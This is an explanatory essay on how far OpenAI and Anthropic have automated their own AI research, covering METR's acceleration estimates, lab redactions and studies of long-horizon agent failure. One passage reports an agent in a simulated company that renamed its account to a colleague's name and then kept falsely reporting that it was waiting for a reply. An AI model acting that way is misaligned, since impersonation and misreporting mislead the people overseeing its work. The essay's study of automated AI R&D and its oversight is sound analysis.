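OpenAI's report of 6 September 2026 mostly measures how much its researchers use agents. Fortune (2026) called it an "unusually granular picture" of automation inside a leading lab. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Until June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

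An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that 3.1 agent-workdays make 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human workday. One agent running day and night would supply 24 of those hours. Researchers run several agents at once, and these agents start subagents to handle parts of a job, so the hours add up quickly.

According to the same report, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day to run agents, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. These figures are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, and The Rundown AI points out that they don't show what the company itself pays to run the agents. Switching to a more expensive model would also raise the figures, even if researchers gave their agents the same jobs.

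The gap between the median of $600 a day and the 90th percentile of $7,000 shows how unevenly researchers use agents. Of every hundred researchers, the top ten together use at least $70,000 worth a day, and the next forty use at least $24,000 worth. The other fifty use at most about $30,000 worth, or roughly a quarter of the total. The 3.1 agent-workdays are an average for the whole organisation, so a typical researcher's agents may run for far fewer hours. OpenAI also counts people who build infrastructure or manage projects as researchers.

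OpenAI also tracks how many agents each person runs at the same time, and about 70% of its researchers use four or more, according to InfoCom. OpenAI uses the daily peak and includes subagents, so a researcher can reach four with a single request that an agent splits among three subagents. Anthropic instead reports a total of about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. Hyperdimensional predicted that the labs' "effective workforces" would grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands within a year or two. Anthropic has already reached that number if every agent counts as a worker, but an agent that spends ten minutes searching a log file can't usefully be counted as one.

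None of these figures measures how much the agents contribute. Suppose a researcher sends five agents to look for the same bug, and each runs for five hours. Four find nothing, and the fifth finds a fault that the researcher could have found in three hours. The lab would record 25 hours of agent time, or about 3.1 agent-workdays, but the researcher would have saved at most three hours, minus the time spent reading five reports. The figures can also understate the agents' contribution. An agent that takes two minutes to spot a mistake in the settings of a month-long training run adds almost nothing to the total, but might save the whole run.

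OpenAI says that research has many possible bottlenecks and that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its usage figures. It also found that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. That number is a closer measure of research output than hours of running time, though it doesn't measure whether the experiments were worth running. The computing power available for experiments had also grown a great deal, and researchers with more chips would run more experiments even without agents.

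OpenAI's breakdown of what researchers use agents for is more informative about Dehghani's claim. OpenAI sorted the text its coding agents produced into the kinds of research work on Epoch AI's list. In January, most of the text was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and run monitoring, but high-level planning remained a minimal share.

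This breakdown doesn't show that agents cannot plan. A plan for a month of experiments may fill one page, while the code for them fills thousands. Planning would therefore account for little of the text even if agents did all of it. Researchers may also enjoy choosing their own directions and never ask an agent to do it. The breakdown is consistent with OpenAI's description of its labs, in which people set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

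OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern", a goal it set in 2025. By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That sounds like AL3 or AL4 on Epoch AI's scale, although over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed at least one human intervention. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

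OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays and Anthropic's 26% can't show which company has automated more of its research, because the first is a ratio of hours and the second is a share of tasks at a certain level of independence. Agents could run for three times as many hours as people while leading almost none of the work, or lead a quarter of it in very few hours. Both companies also sell coding agents, so they have a commercial reason to publish figures that make agents look useful, and Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares to the public. These incentives are a reason to want someone else to check the figures, but not to dismiss them, especially as both companies published caveats that weaken their own figures.

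### What the labs do not disclose

In October, a review by the American research organisation RAND, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), found that several frontier labs report that AI generates most of their new code. But no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. This matches Anthropic's finding that none of its measured work was fully autonomous, and extends it beyond one company. The review cannot rule out that a lab has kept a more capable system secret.

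They also found that AI companies do not systematically report how much of their research they have automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of their models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. Anthropic's index does give a figure for automation, but it is only one company's prototype.

Anthropic has also published figures that set a rough upper limit on the share of its AI research and development computing power used for AI-driven work. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for all AI research and development, and about 12% of the computing power for AI-driven research and development. If the total includes the AI-driven work, that work can't have used much more than half of the computing power, or its safety portion would have exceeded 6% of the total. The real share could be anywhere below that limit.

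The share of ideas that come from AI is the most important missing figure for telling partly automated research from the beginnings of full automation. AI could write 90% of the code at each of two labs. In one, people think of every change to the training recipe and agents test it. In the other, agents suggest most of the changes that make it into the final model. The labs would report the same share of code, and might report similar agent hours and spending, but the second would be much closer to building models without people. Even a lab that wanted to publish the share of ideas that came from AI would have trouble measuring it, because an idea may start as a researcher's hunch, change after an agent's failed experiment, and end up as something neither would have proposed alone.

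Outsiders have had a few chances to see this work inside the labs, but the evidence doesn't always become public. In October, Perrigo's TIME article *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (2026) described a new report as a "rare look" at how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are working towards self-improving AI. The nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic's invitation, but in November the company redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

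Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. If so, labs have the most reason to withhold the most useful evidence about how AI improves AI.

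## Does AI's help make better models arrive sooner?

A lab can write eight times as much code without getting better models any sooner. Suppose its researchers test ten ideas a month, and each idea takes two days to program and a week of computing to test. If agents cut the programming to an hour but the chips are already busy, the lab can't finish any more tests. If it also buys enough chips to test thirty ideas, the extra twenty will probably yield less, because the researchers were already testing their best ten. Something like this may be happening at Anthropic. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a researcher there told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. They now try far more ideas, but many of the extra ones are ideas they wouldn't have thought worth two days' work before.

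A better test is to compare how fast a lab's models improve now with how fast they improved in an earlier period. The ratio of the two rates measures the acceleration, but it doesn't show that AI caused it, since labs also hire researchers, buy chips and invent training methods. To work out how much AI contributed, someone has to estimate how fast the models would have improved without its help, which nobody can observe directly.

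Even a real acceleration may not sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu, 2026), whose authors include two METR researchers, treats AI progress as feedback loops and multiplies the elasticities around each loop. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing grows when another grows by 1%. Suppose that 1% better models raise research output by 0.5%, and 1% more research output makes the next models 0.8% better. The product is 0.4, so each improvement leads to another 0.4 times as large, then one 0.16 times as large, and so on. These extra gains add up to about two-thirds of the original improvement. If the product were above one, each round would be bigger than the last. The paper's rough calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by themselves, though they seem to be getting stronger.

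### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR published the most thorough outside measurement of a frontier lab's acceleration on 5 November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal records. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on agents. They also held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, and Anthropic withheld a few details it considered too sensitive.

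METR measured capability with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A single benchmark is a poor measure of progress over several years, because early models fail nearly every problem and later ones solve nearly all of them. A statistical procedure estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability by finding the values that best reproduce the models' actual scores.

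Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

This estimate depends heavily on whether unreleased models are counted. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions three that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had earlier reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in its Haiku 5.5 documentation, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Outsiders who see only released models can reasonably reach a different conclusion. In September, futurist Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) argued that there was no sign yet of progress speeding up. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could support that view, apart from one jump with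 Claude Mythos, but that the internal models rule it out.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. Those assumptions matter because index points have no natural unit. If a thermometer's degree marks got closer together towards the top, a steadily warming room would seem to heat up faster and faster. In the same way, changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty changes how many points the newest models gain. METR tried several alternatives, most of which fit the data about equally well, and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

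METR's overall judgement also draws on the interviews and other internal data. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it could check this against Anthropic's own records of the compute used in different parts of training. Compute is the obvious alternative explanation because models trained with more of it are usually more capable. But Anthropic was already increasing its training compute before October 2025, and steady growth should produce roughly steady progress, so compute could explain an acceleration only if it had started growing faster.

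That points to algorithmic progress, or better methods rather than more computation. Those methods could come from AI, more researchers or more experiments. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, which is different from AI doing 80% of the research. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI's added help would contribute 0.8, or about 40% of current progress, and Anthropic would have reached a pace of 1.2 without it. That 40% excludes any help AI was already giving in the earlier period.

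METR's 80% is a subjective estimate. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's share has grown since. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Most of AI's contribution came from helping researchers. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. But researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon. Dehghani's missing step may be necessary for full automation, but if METR is right about the doubling, a lab can speed up a great deal without it while people still direct the work.

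### How far can outsiders trust the estimate?

METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evidence METR could not describe includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The missing estimates of algorithmic progress are a particular problem. If faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, better methods probably did. The estimates might show when methods began improving faster, which would let outsiders check whether that happened as researchers began relying on agents.

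METR was allowed to say when an important conclusion depended on redacted evidence. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Publishing all of it would therefore probably not settle the question, but it would let other researchers compare METR's interpretation with their own.

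Bot Mutiny also describes some problems with the process. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to the companies it assesses. METR disclosed all of this itself, which is reassuring about its honesty, but it still depends on that access.

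In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but few readers would have guessed from it that the estimate was so close to two.

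The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Shortly before the review came out, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, as Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* notes.

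### Was Anthropic catching up, or spending more?

A company that has fallen behind can improve quickly by adopting methods its rivals already use. METR accepts that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025, in which case a return to the industry's normal pace would look like an acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggests that either the earlier figures understated Anthropic's progress or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the first explanation is right, 1.4 is probably closer to the real acceleration.

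METR's best evidence against a temporary catch-up comes from the newest unreleased models, which made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a single jump. A company that was only catching up should slow down once it reached the leaders. But this doesn't fully answer the objection, because a slow earlier pace inflates the ratio of the new pace to the old one, however long the new pace lasts.

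Even a lasting speedup can come from a new way of training rather than from AI doing research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and labs turned more to reinforcement learning. In a broader analysis, Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures sped up with reasoning models. Claude was still writing very little of Anthropic's code in 2024, so the pace of progress can nearly double without much automation.

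Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* lists a further shift of training compute towards reinforcement learning as a rival explanation of METR's result. Labs could make this shift without growing their total training compute any faster, so ruling out faster growth does not rule out this explanation.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it takes more research spending than the last, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. They also estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. A lab that gains ten points for $1 billion one year and twenty points for $4 billion the next has doubled its pace, but it pays twice as much per point. To keep up that pace, it would have to continue spending far more than before.

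METR's finding about training compute answers only part of this objection, because a research budget also pays for staff, experiments and the compute that agents use. Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI, mentions sceptics who think Anthropic's gains come from its compute spending, which is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. But if a lab spends another billion dollars running Claude as a researcher and progress speeds up, both the money and the AI contributed. Garicano and Imas give good reason to doubt that the acceleration will sustain itself, but less reason to doubt that it happened.

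Another objection is that AECI favours tasks whose answers a program or a grading model can check. According to an Associated Press story carried by NewsBreak, METR acknowledges that the acceleration may be limited to such tasks, rather than "messy" ones that are harder to define. Better scores on coding problems might not make a model much better at deciding which experiment to run next, and such decisions are a large part of what people still do in the labs. However, METR thinks growth in AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

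Revenue is one check on AI progress that doesn't depend on benchmarks. In spring 2026, Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue had tripled in the first quarter, an annualised growth rate of 81 times. But some of that growth came from taking market share from OpenAI, so not all of it reflected faster progress. After METR's assessment, Overcoming Bias argued that AI companies' revenue had levelled off. Customers may also take months to make full use of a better model, so revenue is a poor measure of how quickly models are improving.

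There is no comparable outside assessment of another lab. OpenAI's own capability trend is 16.4 index points a year, about 17% steeper than Epoch AI's figure of about 14 points a year for the best score by any developer since September 2024. This difference doesn't show that OpenAI has accelerated, because a lab could improve by 16.4 points every year without speeding up. To produce a figure comparable to METR's, OpenAI would have to compare its recent pace with its earlier pace, ideally including unreleased models.

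### Why are researchers' own estimates weak evidence?

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than the index shows. In the March poll, the median respondent reported a fourfold gain in output. In October, employees estimated on average that the most capable internal model made them about twelve times as productive. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express.

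The rise from four to twelve is hard to interpret. The March figure is a median and the October one is an average, which a few very high answers can pull up. The October figure also comes from informal Slack polls, in which people voted with emoji. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

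The meaning of "four times as productive" is also unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a strict interpretation, under which Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up in exchange for having its technical staff do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post's author thinks it very unlikely that Claude is that useful. An engineer could still truthfully report writing code four times as fast.

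People can misjudge AI's effect even on work they have just finished. In 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on real tasks in large open-source projects they had contributed to for years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. According to an IBM article on the trial, the developers expected AI to speed them up by 24%. It made them take 19% longer, yet afterwards they still believed it had sped them up by 20%. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current models, so the slowdown is weak evidence of AI's effect today. The developers' mistake about their own speed is more relevant, because Anthropic's polls rely on the same kind of judgement.

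METR later found this kind of experiment harder to run. It reported in February 2026 that its newer study was missing some of the developers and tasks that AI probably helped most. METR attributed this mainly to developers expecting more from AI, though it had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Because of these gaps, METR considered its new estimate of the productivity gain a likely lower bound. The original trial may also understate how useful AI is now.

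In May 2026, METR gave little weight to a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report. METR criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and said accurate answers are hard to get in similar surveys.

In its survey that month, METR asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing work that was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. A researcher might, for example, use AI to make ten extra charts that are nice to have but don't change any decision. Respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR gave tentative reasons to think that even these answers were too high.

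## What is long-horizon planning, and why are long tasks harder?

Dehghani's phrase "long-horizon" combines at least four separate abilities. To finish a long task, an agent has to plan its steps, execute them reliably, keep track of what it has done, and notice and repair its mistakes. Suppose a lab gives an agent three weeks to make a training method reach the same benchmark score with 10% less computation. People have already chosen the goal, so the agent doesn't need the research judgement to decide whether the project is worth doing.

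Long-horizon planning means choosing and ordering the steps towards a goal, and revising them as results come in. A sensible plan starts with training the unchanged method several times. Identical runs can end with slightly different scores, so the agent needs to know how big a difference has to be before it is unlikely to be chance. The agent would then try its ideas on small models and save the one expensive run for the third week. If the early tests showed that the savings shrink as models grow, it would have to change the plan.

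Execution means carrying out the chosen steps. The agent may launch forty training runs with dozens of settings each, and one mistyped setting can make a good idea look useless. Memory matters on day 15, when the agent compares its latest runs with some from day 4 and has to remember that the earlier runs used an older version of the data. Repair matters when the agent discovers that its best result came from test questions that had accidentally been included in the training data. Correcting the data is easy, but the agent also has to rerun every affected experiment and drop the conclusions it drew from them, including any that shaped the plan for week three.

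Fixing one weakness may not fix another. A larger context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, would help the agent remember day 4 but wouldn't improve a bad plan. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, argues that researchers confuse task length with context window size and with long-term memory. An agent with a small window can finish a long task if the software around it keeps good summaries.

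Researchers also draw the line between planning and execution in different places. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) counts a wrong concrete action as a planning error even when the agent's plan was good, while many other researchers would call it an execution error. Two studies of the same failures can therefore report different numbers of planning errors.

### How small errors add up

If each step succeeds with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result, the chance of completing n steps is p^n. An agent with a 99% chance of success at each step completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. To complete a 1,000-step task half the time, it needs a 99.93% chance of success at each step.

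By the same formula, the number of steps an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s is ln(s)/ln(p). With 99% accuracy per step, the agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps, which rises to 693 steps with 99.9% accuracy. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that progress can look slow on a test of single steps while the length of task that a model can finish grows very quickly.

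Repairing errors can help as much as making fewer of them. If the agent makes an error on 1% of steps but catches and repairs 90% of those errors, only 0.1% of steps leave an unrepaired error, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%.

Agents in published tests repair far fewer errors than that. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that they recovered from 54.8% of 1,202 errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% of 201 errors in web tasks. At those repair rates, the 100-step figure would be about 64% for desktop tasks and 51% for web tasks. Newer models may do better. On the same desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%.

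*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, counting a recovery only if the agent went on to solve the task. It studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, and found that agents recovered after 30.5% of first mistakes. Software agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks, because a failing test or an error message exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19%, because their environment made it harder to find and confirm a fix.

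The three-week project would contain both kinds of mistake. A crashed training run is easy to notice, but leaked test questions raise the score without producing an error message. To catch the leak, the agent has to be suspicious of a better score.

An agent can notice an earlier error and still fail the task. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), six agents resumed their own failed attempts from partway through a task. They completed 15.6% of the runs in which they recognised the earlier error, and 12.2% of those in which they didn't. They often identified the error but did not undo all its consequences.

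*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. In 72% of the 95 failed runs studied, the record contained evidence against the agent's mistaken belief before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. Claude read and labelled the runs, so these percentages depend on its interpretation.

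Errors also come in clusters, but the formula p^n treats them as independent. Rahman and colleagues found that in software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step but 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. If those rates held throughout a 30-step run, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong, and p^n would predict that 23% of runs contain no error. The true figure would be about 40%. Using average accuracy per step can therefore make flawless runs look rarer than they are and greatly understate the risk of another error right after a mistake.

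### Does an AI agent have a half-life?

Steps are hard to count, so METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of METR's early results, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person.

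The chance of success then halves each time the task grows by a fixed amount. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T). Setting this to 0.8 and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of T × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32T. The 99% horizon is about a seventieth of T. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough to 0.32, given the noise in the data.

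Under the model, an agent that completes a day's work half the time would complete two days' work only a quarter of the time, because it has to succeed on both days. This agent has a half-life of one working day, and it would complete a three-week project, or 15 working days, about once in 33,000 attempts. To complete the project 80% of the time, it would need a half-life of about 47 working days.

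From the start, the human results in METR's data did not fit a constant failure rate. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that averaging over people of different ability might have distorted the curve.

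In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A reanalysis of METR's data had let the rate change during a task by adding a number k to the formula, making it 0.5^((t/T)^k). If k is 1, the rate is constant, and if k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Every AI model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, while people had a k of about 0.37. The table shows what these values would mean for an agent and a person with the same 50% horizon.

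| Length of task | Constant rate (k = 1) | Typical AI agent (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

The revised model predicts higher success than the original on very long tasks and lower success on short ones. It also conflicts with *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), which suggests that success should fall even faster than a constant rate implies because agents so rarely undo early errors.

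A falling overall failure rate doesn't prove that agents become less likely to fail as they work on a task, though. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on hard tasks and ten hours on easy ones, and the test contains equal numbers of each. It will complete 41% of the four-hour tasks and 29% of the eight-hour tasks. If its overall failure rate were constant, it would complete only 17% of the eight-hour tasks. The overall rate therefore falls, even though the rate on each kind of task is constant. Ord pointed out this possibility in 2025.

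Tasks of the same length can also differ in difficulty. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because METR doesn't model this variation. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein said that one intuition behind the measure is the number of actions a task requires, but that some tasks in the suite take long mainly because they demand expertise. A person might spend a whole day on one hard idea, and p^n doesn't describe such a task well.

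METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a logistic curve to each agent's results instead of using either of Ord's models. The logistic curve fits the data slightly better than Ord's model with k. The two give nearly the same results around the 50% horizon, but at 99%, the model with k gives a horizon only a twentieth as long as the logistic curve does. A lab that wanted to leave an agent alone for three weeks would care most about high success rates, where the estimates are least certain.

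### What happens when researchers supply the plan?

A half-life can't show whether failures come from bad plans or from mistakes in carrying them out. To isolate execution, Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and all the knowledge they needed. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with integers from −99 to 99. On every turn, the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

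Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But without reasoning first, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen and Gemma models tested, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Its accuracy on each turn also declined as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues altered the record of the models' earlier answers. The more wrong answers they inserted, the more mistakes the models made next, as if continuing the pattern, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. It still affected larger models, but not Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one turn at least 80% of the time, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

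Reasoning hasn't fully removed the problem. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models, many of them trained to reason, written lists of simple arithmetic steps. Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step lists to 20% on 95-step lists. It also fell by about 24 percentage points when steps could use values from up to seven steps back instead of only the most recent values, which suggests memory was part of the difficulty. The average includes some very small models, but the accuracy of the largest, Kimi K2.5, also fell by more than 55 points between the shortest and longest lists.

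A lab's agent would write a short program to do this arithmetic. Pai and Xian (2026) ran a test closer to that situation in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*. They had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a kind of digital fingerprint of a text, using tools that did the calculations perfectly. The model only had to make 196 tool calls in the right order and carry four numbers from one call to the next. With the more successful of two hosting services, 34 runs produced a fingerprint, and 21 of those fingerprints were correct. Another 71 runs produced none, although some of those were development runs that the researchers had aborted.

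When Pai and Xian removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context, its success rate collapsed. Sinha and colleagues had found that removing earlier turns helped models that didn't reason, because it hid their mistakes from them. A long record can therefore help or harm an agent, depending on what is in it.

Correcting errors well can make up for imperfect steps. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes more than a million moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed it without a mistake by using separate agents for each move and sampling answers until one led by k votes. If each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes agree, the right answer wins with probability p^k/(p^k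 + (1−p)^k). With p = 0.99, requiring a lead of three votes would solve the whole puzzle about 34% of the time, and a lead of four about 99% of the time.

Voting fails if a model keeps making the same mistake. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found a few "hard steps" in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, where models were wrong more than half the time even when given the winning strategy. On those steps, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. When votes disagree, the paper's method has the model work out eight moves ahead, so that a bad move can be caught if it leads to a contradiction. With this method, OpenAI's o4-mini solved a 195-move version in 76% of runs.

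These experiments show that bad execution alone can ruin a long task, but the researchers had done the planning, so the experiments don't show that planning is easy. If an agent has three options a day, a 15-day project offers more than 14 million possible sequences, and the option that looks best today may not lead to a finished project. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) tested this by telling the planner what every action would lead to. Choosing the best-looking next step still worked much worse as the required plan got longer, while looking ahead held up better.

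Poor execution also seems to explain less of the failure in more realistic work. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found that better ways of executing a chosen plan raised success from 48% to 92% in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software problems, they raised it only from 36% to 44%. In Rahman and colleagues' runs, faulty actions were the most common mistakes, but most resulted from an earlier error. Reasoning or planning errors were the first mistake in 46% of the runs that went wrong. That figure doesn't separate bad plans from false beliefs, so it doesn't show how often planning itself was at fault.

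### Why is it hard to train a model on long tasks?

Reinforcement learning depends on scored attempts, and in the three-week project the score might come only after 2,000 actions. An attempt may succeed despite a wasted week, or fail because one wrong setting spoiled excellent work, so a single score at the end doesn't show which actions were good. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Chen and colleagues found that the field usually responds by scoring individual steps as well.

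Rare success also makes training harder. A common training method compares a group of attempts at the same task, and the model learns nothing if they all fail. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, a group of 64 attempts has a 47% chance of containing at least one success. If it succeeds 0.1% of the time, the chance is 6%.

Each attempt is also slow and uses a lot of compute, because the agent has to start training runs and wait for them to finish. If one attempt at the project uses 1,000 chip-hours, 64 attempts use 64,000, and the lab has still trained the model on only one project.

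Scoring individual steps requires someone or something that can recognise a bad one. Rahman and colleagues asked six frontier models to find the first mistake in long runs, and even the best found it in fewer than a third of the runs. A much smaller model they trained on human-labelled steps did better. Using it to choose among several finished attempts raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer use, though only from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench. Chen and colleagues warn that if labs use the same idea of progress to train agents and to test them, a flaw in that idea could go unnoticed.

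Academic attempts at training for longer tasks have had mixed results, mostly on tasks far shorter than a research project:

- *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared training on shorter and longer examples. The longest raised the pass rate on five tasks from 50% to 80%, and more of the agent's successes involved repairing an error. Five tasks are too few to settle much.
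- *SERO* (2026) raised success in familiar ALFWorld tasks from 90% to 99% when the plan had five steps or fewer, but made almost no difference when it had seven or more. In unfamiliar settings, it did help with the longer plans.
- *Anticipatory Planning for Multimodal AI Agents* (2026) found that training a planner to predict more than about ten steps ahead made it worse, because errors in the distant predictions made the rewards noisy.
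- *Planner Matters!* (2026) split the work between a planner and an executor, and got better results from training only the planner than from training only the executor or both together.

### Notes, summaries and teams of agents

Labs can also improve an agent's harness. Chen and colleagues report that a better harness lets the same model complete longer tasks, and that nobody yet knows how much of this ability comes from the model itself. An agent's time horizon could therefore grow even if the model became no better at planning.

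A long project eventually overflows the model's context window, so the harness replaces older material with a summary. The summary can help by leaving out failed attempts that might mislead the model. But it might also keep the scores from day 4 and omit that those runs used older data.

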